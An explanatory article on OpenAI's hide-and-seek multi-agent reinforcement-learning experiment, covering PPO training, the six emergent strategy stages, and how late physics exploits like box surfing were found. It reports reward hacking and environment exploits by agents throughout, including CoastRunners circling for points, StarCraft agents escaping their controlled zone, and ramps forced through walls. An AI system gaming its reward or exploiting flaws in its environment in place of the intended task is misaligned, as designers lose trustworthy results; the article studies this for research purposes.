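# Late environment exploits in long multi-agent reinforcement-learning runs: the hide-and-seek case and what it shows

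## How was the hide-and-seek game set up, and how did the agents learn?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against one another in a small virtual arena. The agents moved randomly at first, but over hundreds of millions of games they learned to build shelters, break into them and defend them again. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe six stages of strategy. They had originally believed that the fourth, in which hiders put the ramps out of the seekers' reach, would be the last. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, that stage came after roughly 110 million games, and the fifth came after almost 390 million. In the fifth stage, seekers rode around the arena on top of boxes by exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics that nobody on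 the team had planned for.

The rules of the game and the way the agents learned from it explain why learning could look finished when it was not.

### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how solid bodies move and collide. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly arranged walls and rooms that no agent can move. A game, called an episode, lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the episode (96 steps), which gives the hiders time to run away or move the boxes and ramps.

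An agent moves by turning and applying a force to itself along the floor. It can also grab a nearby object and drag it along, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. An agent receives information only about things in front of it and in its line of sight, so a seeker cannot see a hider on the other side of a wall.

The reward depends almost entirely on whether seekers can see hiders. Everyone gets zero during the preparation phase. At every time step after that, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if any seeker sees any hider, and seekers get the reverse. A hidden hider therefore loses a point whenever a seeker sees a teammate. Over the 144 steps that count, an agent's total from this rule can range from −144 to +144. Quanta describes seekers as losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round, which is less precise than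 the actual rule. The only other term is a penalty of −10 for an agent that goes too far outside the play area.

Agents earned no points for building shelters or climbing ramps. OpenAI stresses in its own account of the project that they had no explicit incentive to interact with objects, or even to explore. Using a tool increased an agent's reward only through its effect on visibility. The same was true of the physics exploits, because the reward had no term that distinguished a clever shelter from a glitch.

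The scoring also helps explain how the researchers could misjudge when learning was over. One team's gain is the other team's loss, so seekers who see a hider half the time average about zero, whether both teams are beginners or both have mastered forts and ramps. OpenAI likewise calls reward an insufficient measure in games between learning agents, since a flat curve can mean that both sides are improving equally or that neither is improving.

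### Practice against copies

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as learning to maximize a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. Nobody showed them examples of good play. Training changed the policy, here a neural network that takes in what an agent observes and outputs a probability for each action it could take. For example, a hider standing next to a box near an open doorway might at first grab the box one time in ten. If games in which it does so tend to go better, training makes the grab more likely.

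The agents learned through self-play, in which their opponents were copies of the same learner. In the reported runs, all agents shared one set of network parameters, so a single network played both hider and seeker, but each agent had its own observations and memory. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate parameters instead, the runs still reached all six stages but needed more games.

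Self-play matters because it changes the task as the player improves. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind illustrate this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) with a solitaire version of Go. A lone player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The paper uses the term autocurriculum for the sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another without a designer. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that chases well has solved its problem until the hiders start blocking doorways. Chasing then earns less reward under the same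 rules, so the seeker has to change its policy.

Leibo and colleagues call this effect "exploration by exploitation." An agent that always does what currently seems best will still end up in new situations, because its opponents keep changing what is best.

They do not promise that this goes on forever. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, so the learners can cycle through the same challenges. Forgetting can have the same result, because an old strategy can return if a policy loses the ability to beat it. Successful self-play systems usually guard against this by also playing a wide range of older policies. The theory available in 2019 therefore allowed for both a run that kept producing new strategies and one that stalled or cycled, but it offered no way to tell during a long quiet stretch which kind of run was under way.

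### The learning rule

A batch of games contains a very large number of actions, most of which had little to do with the result. To sort them, the training method estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. The estimate relies on a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come. Suppose it predicts +10 for a hider over the rest of the game, the hider drags a box across a doorway, and the hider then collects +40. The drag gets an advantage of about +30. (The real calculation counts later rewards for slightly less and mixes in later predictions, but the idea is the same.)

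During hide-and-seek training, the value function received the full state of the arena, including everything that walls hid from the agent. The policy still chose actions from the agent's own view, and the value function was used only to grade those actions afterwards, so the players got no unfair help. The extra information made the grades fairer. If a seeker was about to come round the corner, the value function already predicted a low reward for the hider, so the hider's last action was not marked down for an outcome it did not cause.

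The advantages then determine how to change the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the right direction, which in simplified notation is

$$g = \text{average of } \left[A \times \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A$ is the estimated advantage. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to make that action more likely. The update raises the action's probability if $A$ is positive and lowers it if $A$ is negative, with a stronger effect when $A$ is larger in magnitude. The average runs over all the actions in the batch.

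The trouble with this rule is that it tempts the user to squeeze several updates out of the same games, and the policy can then lurch a long way on thin evidence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that OpenAI used for hide-and-seek, limits the lurch. It compares the new policy with the one that played the games, through the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

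and maximizes

$$L = \text{average of } \min\left(\rho A,\ \rho_{\text{clip}} A\right)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{clip}}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and the hide-and-seek runs used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the hider grabs the box 10% of the time and the grab had a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising that probability to 12%, but going higher gains nothing more from this batch. If the advantage was negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 8%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it limits only changes in the direction the advantage favors. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, for example by making a good action rarer, the unclipped term applies in full, so the error can still be corrected.

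The clip makes a large difference. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, also in MuJoCo, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method averaged 0.82. With no clip or penalty, it averaged −0.39, worse than random, because it did very badly on one task. The formula is still a standard reference point nine years later. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents it as background for training language models.

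In this form of PPO, the clip limits how much the policy changes in each round of updates, but not how much it changes over a whole run, because the new policy becomes the "old" one after every round. An action whose probability rose by 20% per round would go from one in a million to one in two in 72 rounds. The policy is held back by what the agents try, since the rule can only evaluate actions they actually take. A sequence of moves that never occurs in the batch has no advantage estimate, however much reward it would have produced.

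### Exploits and flawed rewards

Seekers that rode boxes to the hiders' shelters were rewarded for seeing hiders, as the designers intended, but the designers had not intended them to get there that way. This behavior, called box surfing, is an environment exploit, meaning a behavior that earns the stated reward through a property of the simulator or task setup that the designers did not intend.

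A flawed reward is a different problem from a flaw in the environment. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who play it try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used that score as the reward. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The agent was using the game's ordinary mechanics, and the fault was in treating the score as a measure of winning the race.

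The difference affects how a designer would notice the problem. Logging how often the boat finished the race would have exposed the CoastRunners failure at once, because the score rose while the number of finishes did not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record like this of the real task to detect reward hacking. It lists simulator bugs as a different failure, recognizable by behavior that should be impossible. In hide-and-seek, a log of hiders found would not have revealed box surfing, so someone had to watch the games.

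Reward hacking, broadly, means scoring well on the reward signal without doing the task the designers meant, but many researchers, including Dharna and colleagues, also use the term for environment exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists environment-level exploits as one of its four classes. Dharna and colleagues concede that the line between a bad reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy, and an early hide-and-seek exploit falls on that line. In the first versions of the game, the floor had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The team changed the environment by putting walls around the arena and, presumably as a backup, changed the reward by adding the penalty for straying outside it.

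Something similar happened with agents that learned to command units in the video game StarCraft II. They learned to leave the zone in which the training software controlled them, at which point the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought the battle for them. The developers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues remark that the same behavior would have counted as reward hacking if the developers had added a penalty instead, so the label depends to some extent on how the problem is fixed.

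Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, like the reward. In their view, the underlying problem is the designers' unstated assumptions about the simulator, rather than the simulator bug itself. Designers often leave these assumptions unstated because the detail never occurred to them. The hide-and-seek team had no rule against an agent moving a box while standing on it, and had not seen the need for one.

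## What did the agents learn, in what order and after how much training?

Box surfing was the fifth of six strategies, and the seekers reached it only after the two teams had countered each other three times. The training totals below for the first five stages come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The paper's text gives no total for the sixth, so that one comes from Quanta Magazine.

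| Stage | New strategy | Games so far | Wait since the previous stage | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | From the start | – | Hiders lose points unless they get out of sight |
| 2 | Fort building (hiders) | About 25 million | 25 million | Seekers lose points for as long as the fort holds |
| 3 | Ramp use (seekers) | About 100 million | 75 million | Hiders inside a fort lose points again |
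| 4 | Ramp defense (hiders) | About 110 million | 10 million | Seekers can no longer bring a ramp to the fort |
| 5 | Box surfing (seekers) | About 380 million | 270 million | Forts stop protecting hiders, even with the ramps locked away |
| 6 | Surf defense (hiders) | About 458 million | Nearly 80 million | Seekers lose the boxes they ride on, if the hiders lock them in time |

### From chasing to ramp defense

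At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased, both crudely. Once the seekers could chase, running was a poor way to stay out of sight. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using their 96-step head start to push boxes together or against walls and lock them there. Seekers cannot unlock what hiders have locked, so a closed fort kept them out. If it held for the whole game, each hider scored +144 and each seeker −144.

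The seekers needed a way over the fort's wall, since chasing faster didn't help. They took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against it, climb up and jump in. If a seeker gets into the fort 50 steps after the chase begins and keeps the hiders in view from then on, each hider gains 50 points and then loses 94, for a total of −44 instead of +144.

Within about 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and lock them before the seekers could move. Quanta also shows hiders pulling a ramp into the fort with them. Presumably they learned this quickly because they already dragged and locked boxes during the preparation phase and only had to do the same with ramps.

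### The stage that was supposed to be the last

Baker and colleagues reasonably expected learning to stop there. As far as they could see, the hiders had taken away the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall, and the seekers had no other way in.

The guess overlooked that seekers can still climb a locked ramp, even though they can't move it. After about 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to the edge of the play area, climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent drag a box while standing on it. OpenAI acknowledged that the team did not know its environment supported some of the six strategies. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, said this box surfing was probably the biggest surprise.

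Training continued after the seekers learned box surfing, and the last strategy to appear was the hiders' defense against it. They learned to lock the boxes before building their shelter, so that seekers had nothing to ride. Many retellings make the exploit the climax instead. VentureBeat, for instance, introduces box surfing with the word "Finally" and mentions the defense only afterwards, in a passage about teamwork.

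Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered this defense, although *Ready or Not*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it unbeatable. Baker and colleagues think the reward probably fell because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. In the most crowded version of the game, a lone hider has 96 steps to handle nine boxes and two ramps. That is fewer than nine steps per object, including travel, and the hider still needs a shelter. Teammates helped less than one might expect. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

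There is little evidence for the paper's suggestion that the six strategies are probably the only ones possible in this environment, though it may be right. The published curves end at 500 million games, roughly 40 million after the surf defense appeared. The seekers had previously gone about 270 million games without a new strategy, so a seventh strategy that took similarly long to appear would have emerged well after the curves end.

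### How much training this was

At 240 steps per game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps of simulated play. A person who watched one game a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to see them all. The computers were much faster. Baker told Benson that around 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole experiment, nearly 500 million games, took less than five days. (The article's subheading gives 4,000 as the total number of games, which is wrong.)

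Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, and 34 hours to reach ramp defense. At that speed, box surfing, which came at about 380 million games, would have appeared after about 98 hours, early on the fifth day. No new strategy took hold in the more than two and a half days between them. Anyone who stopped the run on the third or fourth day would have had good grounds for reporting four stages.

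The stage-by-stage narrative puts ramp defense at about 110 million games, not 132.3 million. The two figures probably measure slightly different things. The narrative gives round numbers for when each behavior appeared, counted as waits of 25, 75 and 10 million games. The 132.3 million figure comes from an experiment on the scale of training, which required a precise point at which a run counted as having reached stage 4, and a new behavior takes time to become established. The choice of figure modestly affects the main comparison. The wait for box surfing was about two and a half times as long as all the training before it if counted from 110 million games, and a little under twice as long if counted from 132.3 million.

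The press figures vary more, and some are mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* puts ramp use at 75 million games and the next stage at about 85 million, apparently because the writer mistook a wait of 75 million games for a running total. *Ready or Not* puts box surfing at around 450 million, which is close to Quanta's figure for the defense against it. Quanta gives "almost 390 million" for box surfing, and the small difference from the paper's 380 million could come from rounding or a slightly different reading of the same curve.

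The paper's number for surfing is imprecise because the paper gives no threshold, such as seekers surfing in half of all games. The number marks roughly when the behavior became noticeable, and some seeker may have ridden a box by accident long before.

### How the researchers recognized a new stage

Baker and colleagues ran the training three times with different random seeds and plotted the average along with each run. Three runs are enough to show that the sequence happened more than once, but too few to say much about how widely its timing varies.

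In each run, the researchers recorded how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many of each were locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. Only hiders can act during preparation, so measuring that phase separately helps to tell the teams apart. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes in that phase. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main part of the game. When hiders learned the surf defense, they locked more boxes during preparation.

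Box surfing left the weakest sign of any strategy, which the paper describes as a slight increase in box movement during the main phase. This is awkward because nobody expected the strategy. A seeker who pushes a box across the floor adds the same amount to total box movement as one who rides it the same distance. OpenAI acknowledges the general limitation, noting that absolute movement does not even show the direction in which agents moved an object.

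In hindsight, an obvious better statistic is the number of steps that seekers spend on top of a moving box, which would have revealed surfing at once. But somebody would have had to imagine box surfing before adding that counter, and nobody had. That left watching the games, so the paper supports its stages with videos and with traces of where agents and objects went. The authors expect this kind of observation to become impractical as environments grow.

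### Why the reward curve was a poor guide

Under the scoring rule, both teams can improve while the reward curve stays flat. A rising curve is ambiguous too. Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots against each other, and they point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that a population's score can rise because it got better or because its opponents got worse.

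The surf defense is another case, in which the hiders learned something useful while their reward fell. Suppose seekers surf to the shelter in 20% of games. Later they attempt it in 60% of games, but the hiders have learned to lock boxes and stop a third of the attempts. The seekers now succeed in 40% of games, so the hiders are worse off than before, even though their defense works.

Hiders can still learn while they are losing, because the advantage compares an action's result with the policy's current average, not with rewards from earlier in training. If hiders facing box-surfing seekers usually finish on −60, and those who lock an extra box finish on −40, locking the box has an advantage of +20, so training makes it more common even though both results are bad.

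This is a reason for caution about inferring strategies from a training curve, as researchers still do. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes training in which an attacker and a team of defenders adapt to each other, and suggests that dips in the defenders' survival time "likely" mark moments when the attacker found an effective new strategy. That is plausible, and the equivalent guess would have been right for some of the hide-and-seek stages. But someone who credited the hiders with a new defense only when their reward recovered would have missed the surf defense.

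### Ratings and tournaments

An obvious alternative is to rate the agents as one rates chess players. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

Under Elo, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. If researchers keep old copies of the policy and have new ones play them, the ratings can show progress that the reward curve does not, because the old copies do not change. OpenAI accepts that Elo has this advantage, as does TrueSkill, a related system that also handles team games. But it objects that a higher rating does not show whether the agents found a new strategy or got better at an old one. A seeker policy could gain 200 points by learning to surf or by getting its ramps to the wall a little sooner.

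Elo also works poorly when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that a single number per player cannot represent such a game. All three choices would get the same rating, so the formula would predict an even contest between rock and scissors. Simione and Nolfi report that such cycles were the most common outcome of earlier experiments in competitive evolution. In hide-and-seek, a hider that spends its preparation time locking every box might build a worse fort against a seeker that can only chase.

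Researchers who evolve competing programs have long used tournaments to check for this. In a "master tournament," which Simione and Nolfi recommend, saved agents play opponents from both earlier and later in the run. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a stricter version, the dominance tournament, and credits it to Stanley and Miikkulainen. The best player of each generation plays 288 games against each previous dominant strategy, and becomes the new dominant strategy only if it beats them all.

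A tournament of this sort might well have flagged the hide-and-seek seekers at 380 million games as something new, if they beat hiders that had held off every earlier seeker. Someone would still have had to find out what those seekers were doing. A tournament run at 200 million games would have given no warning of box surfing, because it could have compared only the policies that existed by then.

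Current evaluations of AI systems in games have the same limitation. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank language models across ten games. They give each model an overall Elo rating, but because one rating merges different abilities, they also profile each model's skills. To build the profiles, 15 AI researchers rated how heavily each game draws on six abilities, including planning, spatial reasoning and reasoning about other players. Because people chose these abilities in advance, a profile could show an improvement in spatial reasoning without showing that it came from a trick like riding a box.

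## How did the physics exploits work?

To ride a box, a seeker had to combine several ordinary moves with one that should have been impossible. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* traces an example game in which a lone hider locked both ramps and shut itself inside a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. A seeker got in as follows:

1. It grabbed a loose square box and dragged it next to one of the locked ramps.
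2. It climbed the ramp.
3. It moved from the ramp onto the top of the box.
4. It grabbed the box it was standing on.
5. It applied a force to itself in the direction of the fort, and the box moved with it.
6. It rode to the edge of the fort and dropped inside.

The seeker needed the ramp because agents have no jump action. They can turn and push themselves in any direction along the floor, but not upward, and the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine. Because the hider had locked the ramps far from the fort, the seeker also needed a box. It used a locked ramp to climb onto the box, then rode the box across the arena to the fort.

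### Why the box moved

The exploit happens in steps 4 and 5. At every time step, an agent chooses separately whether to move, grab and lock, so it can hold an object and push itself at the same time. A grabbed object stays at the same distance and angle from the agent until the agent lets go. An agent can grab only nearby objects in front of it. A seeker could still grab the box it was standing on, presumably because the simulator ignored height when checking whether an object was in front. A seeker near the back edge of the box, facing its middle, would then meet the condition.

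In hide-and-seek, the movement force acted directly on the agent, in the same way whether the agent was on the floor, on top of a box or in midair. A person, by contrast, walks by pushing backward against the floor, which pushes the person forward.

Suppose a person stands on a crate, holds on to it and tries to drive it forward with their feet. Whatever force $F$ the crate exerts on the person, the person exerts an equal force on the crate in the opposite direction. The two cancel, so there is nothing left to drive the pair across the floor. In the simulator, the agent received the forward force without anything receiving the backward one. If the agent has mass $m_a$, the box has mass $m_b$, and friction with the floor resists with force $f$, the pair moves according to

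$$(m_a + m_b) \times \text{acceleration} = F - f$$

The box slides whenever the seeker's push exceeds the friction. Roughly the same equation applies to an agent that drags a box while standing on the floor, although a rider's weight adds to the friction under the box. Grabbing the box makes the seeker and the box move as one. Without the grab, the force would tend to carry the seeker off the edge.

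Neither rule looks like a mistake on its own. The simulated agents are spheres without legs, so applying a force directly is an easy way to move them. A grab that ignores height is a reasonable shortcut in a game designers expect to take place on the floor. Designers could have prevented surfing by turning off the movement force when an agent wasn't touching the floor, or by not letting agents grab a box they were standing on. The OpenAI team did neither in the reported runs, and the hiders stopped surfing by locking the boxes.

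### Running away forever

Box surfing let seekers into forts. An early hider trick relied on the same grab and made forts unnecessary: the hider backed away forever behind a held object. A held object keeps its position relative to the agent, so a hider can walk backward and keep the object between itself and the seeker. On a floor without edges, a seeker that moves no faster than the hider can never catch up.

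Sources differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that in the initial builds the hiders "would always win." The technology site Packt Hub reports that hiders learned to run off with a box "in rare cases," when training included no penalty for leaving the play area. These accounts could both be true if few training runs produced the trick but hiders who learned it always won, or if they describe different versions of the game.

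An experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that the game's settings mattered a great deal. They trained agents in seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness. In two versions, both with one agent per team and no walls, hiders learned to run away using boxes as movable shields, and training produced only two stages of strategy. With teams of one to three agents and still no walls, training reached four stages, probably because a box can block one seeker's view but is much less useful against three seekers coming from different sides. The experiment does not show how often hiders ran away *endlessly*, since these hiders may have stayed within bounds.

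The team added a −10 penalty for straying outside an 18-meter square. If it applies at every time step, like the other rewards, a hidden hider outside the square gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step. A hider seen inside the square gets −1, so escaping is far worse than being seen.

### Ramps through walls and seekers in the air

When the arena had walls, hiders found a new exploit. According to OpenAI's description, which Dharna and colleagues quote and explain, hiders abused the simulator's contact physics to get rid of ramps. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. Benson also reports that agents pushed ramps out through the outside walls at certain angles. Quanta Magazine says the simulator prevented real-world impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently did not always stop ramps from passing through them.

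OpenAI does not explain the failure in detail, but physics engines are generally prone to this sort of error. They move objects in small time steps, so a hard push can make two solid objects overlap slightly before the engine forces them apart. When an agent jams a ramp into a corner against two walls, this correction can push the ramp through one of them.

Ejecting the ramps from the arena would have been a better defense than locking them, if hiders could do it reliably, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp. Hiders who ejected both ramps during their head start would also have prevented box surfing.

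The researchers penalized agents for taking objects outside the environment in a simpler version of the game, which has one enclosed room in a corner. For the main version, Baker and colleagues mention only a penalty for agents that leave the environment themselves. Hiders in the simpler version could not lock ramps, so they had an extra reason to get rid of the ramp, but they learned to pull it into their room instead of taking it outside the environment.

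In a September 2019 post, which The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI reported that seekers found they can launch themselves upward when they "run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle". Seekers ordinarily use a ramp to climb over a wall, but in a launch the collision throws the seeker into the air, even though its own actions include no upward force.

Some of this could happen without a glitch. A slope turns forward motion into upward motion, and an agent that converted all of its speed $v$ into height would rise by $v^2/2g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. But OpenAI announced that the agents had used tools to "break our simulated physics," which suggests that at least some of their tricks went beyond ordinary physics. A physics engine that forces jammed objects apart can add speed that they did not have before. OpenAI gave no heights or speeds that would settle whether the launches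 were glitches, and it did not mention a fix.

### Was box surfing a bug or a legitimate move?

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six strategies that show how competition can produce sophisticated behavior. Later in the same paper, they also list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment," and they call for research on how to generate environments without such unwanted behaviors.

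There is a good case that surfing was legitimate. Seekers earned their reward for seeing hiders, and surfing seekers did see them. Quanta Magazine points out that nothing in the algorithms explicitly prohibited climbing on boxes. Hiders could also counter surfing with an action they already had, so it did not ruin the game as endless running did.

Being physically impossible doesn't by itself make box surfing an exploit, because ordinary play in this game is physically impossible too. A hider can lock a box with a single action, and then no seeker can move it, however hard it pushes. Fort building relies on locking but isn't usually called an exploit, because the designers added locking on purpose, to see what agents would do with it.

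Dharna and colleagues raise the better objection, arguing that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human might try, without the use of flaws in the physics engine. The designers hoped that agents in a physically realistic world would learn skills relevant to people. Pushing a ramp against a wall is such a skill, and a robot could use it in a warehouse, but trying to surf a crate would not move a real robot.

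Researchers who train robots in simulation therefore have to remove box surfing, but those studying how competition produces new strategies can leave it in. For them, it is arguably the most informative of the six stages, because the game's designers did not expect it and so could not have designed the game to produce it.

OpenAI attributed box surfing to the agents' actuation mechanism, meaning the way the team had defined movement, although Dharna and colleagues, who quote that explanation, call the behavior a bug in the physics simulator. The physics engine correctly calculated what happens when a force acts on an agent attached to a box, but the force itself was questionable. When a ramp passes through a wall, the fault is in the engine, which should keep solid objects apart, so better physics software would have prevented that exploit but not box surfing.

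### Comparable cases

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 accounts of surprising behavior, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. Several help show that box surfing falls between a clever move and a malfunction.

The clearest malfunction among them comes from Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom* by predicting what the game would do next. In some rounds, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy will usually fail in the real game because it relies on situations in which the imitation is wrong. Box surfing works within hide-and-seek because the simulator is the game itself, and it would fail only if the skill were tried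 in the physical world.

The StarCraft II agents that handed their battle to the game's built-in AI are a harder case. Their side won, so like the surfing seekers, they achieved the stated goal. But they had learned only to walk away, whereas the surfing seekers had learned to move boxes, use ramps and find hiders. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing.

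The same StarCraft project had already run into a flawed reward. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, but some units' shields grow back. Agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then hit them again instead of finishing the enemy off. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents began escaping the simulator after the team patched this flaw.

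Behaviors at the other end of the range surprised the researchers without breaking anything. Dharna and colleagues describe their work as a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection by Lehman and colleagues about programs and robots that researchers evolve by repeated variation and selection. In one case from the collection, a search for varied ways of walking produced a six-legged robot that flipped upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

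Batra and colleagues later saw much the same thing with a simulated humanoid. They were looking for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, and they assumed that zero was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down. They had also removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along the ground with its hips, keeping each foot in the air almost all the time. This movement doesn't require faulty physics, and a person could do it.

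### Which exploits have a known date

Box surfing is the only hide-and-seek exploit with a published onset.

| Exploit | What is known about its timing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | After about 380 million games | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Endless running | In initial builds, with no game count | Outer walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Forcing ramps through walls | No date | Penalty for taking objects outside, in the simpler version |
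| Launching off ramps | No date | No fix reported |
| StarCraft agents leaving their area | In the first experiments without extra rewards for partial progress, with no training count | Changed boundary rules |

Box surfing appeared late, but other exploits appeared early in their projects. Endless running occurred in the initial builds of hide-and-seek, and Ha and Schmidhuber saw the vanishing fireballs in their initial experiments. These exploits may still have appeared late in a training run, because a team can train its first build for a long time. These examples therefore don't establish whether exploits usually come early or late in training.

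The ramp exploits are undated, but the game's incentives suggest how early each could have become useful. Hiders gain nothing by ejecting a ramp until seekers use ramps, which happened after about 100 million games in the reported runs. Seekers gain little by launching themselves over a wall until hiders shelter behind one, and hiders began building forts after about 25 million games. In a run with similar timing, training would have done little to reinforce either trick before those points, though agents could have found them by accident.

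A selection effect also makes late exploits look more typical than they are. Designers fix the exploits they notice, so one found in the first week of a project will usually be gone before the published long run. For example, agents could hardly discover endless running at 380 million games, because the team had already fenced in the arena. The exploits left for the final run are mostly those that earlier training did not reveal. The anecdote collections cannot correct for this, because they leave out runs in which nothing odd happened and rarely record how much training came before an exploit.

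## Why did box surfing take 380 million episodes?

There are two plausible explanations. Seekers may have had little incentive to surf until hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Or they may have had an incentive for a long time but been slow to find the trick, because it takes a sequence of moves that rarely occur together. The lack of incentive can explain about the first 110 million episodes. Slow search better explains the other 270 million, though the evidence is indirect.

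### When surfing began to pay

If seekers can already get into most forts with ramps, box surfing helps them only in the remaining episodes, and it takes longer. Once hiders drag the ramps away and lock them, surfing is worth nearly as much as getting into a fort. Hiders began locking the ramps away at about 110 million episodes, a little under a third of the way to 380 million.

Even this may overstate how much the late incentive mattered. Hiders were building forts by 25 million games, and seekers had no good way in until they learned to use ramps at about 100 million. A seeker that surfed during that period would have earned plenty of reward. Seekers presumably learned to use ramps first because it is simpler. The seeker only has to bring the ramp to the wall and climb, while surfing requires it to get onto a box and then grab the box from above.

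The late incentive could explain more of the wait if it grew slowly. Hiders did not all start locking both ramps at the same time, and a seeker that finds one ramp loose can still use it, so the payoff from surfing would have risen as hiders locked the ramps more reliably. But hiders would have had to stay unreliable for a very long time to account for another 270 million episodes.

### A toy model of a slow start

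In a small model, a sudden change can follow a long quiet period even when the incentive never changes, although the pattern looks like the effect of a new incentive.

Suppose a seeker chooses between two behaviors, surfing and circling the fort, and surfing earns $D$ more points on average. The policy gives each behavior a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two behaviors, only the difference $z$ between the scores matters, and the probability of surfing is

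$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Surfing occurs in a share $p$ of games. Its advantage is $(1-p)D$, a little less than $D$, because the policy's average already includes some surfing. Circling occurs in the other games, with an advantage of $-pD$. When the basic policy gradient averages over both, it raises the surfing score at a rate of $Dp(1-p)$ and lowers the other score at the same rate, so the difference between them grows at

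$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2Dp(1-p)$$

Here $t$ measures the amount of training, with the learning rate folded in. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives the same expression for a learner with two options. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2Dp^2(1-p)^2$$

The probability enters twice, and this is what makes the start so slow. A rare behavior supplies few examples to learn from, and each improvement in its score barely moves a probability that is close to zero. While $p$ is small, the equation says that $1/p$ falls at a steady rate of $2D$. If surfing starts at probability $p_0$, it therefore takes off after a time of roughly

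$$t \approx \frac{1}{2Dp_0}$$

A behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. The exact solution with $D = 1$ gives these times:

| Share of games with the better behavior | Time when it starts at 1% | Time when it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 0 |
| 0.2% | – | 251 |
| 1% | 0 | 452 |
| 2% | 26 | 478 |
| 10% | 47 | 500 |
| 50% | 54 | 506 |
| 90% | 61 | 513 |

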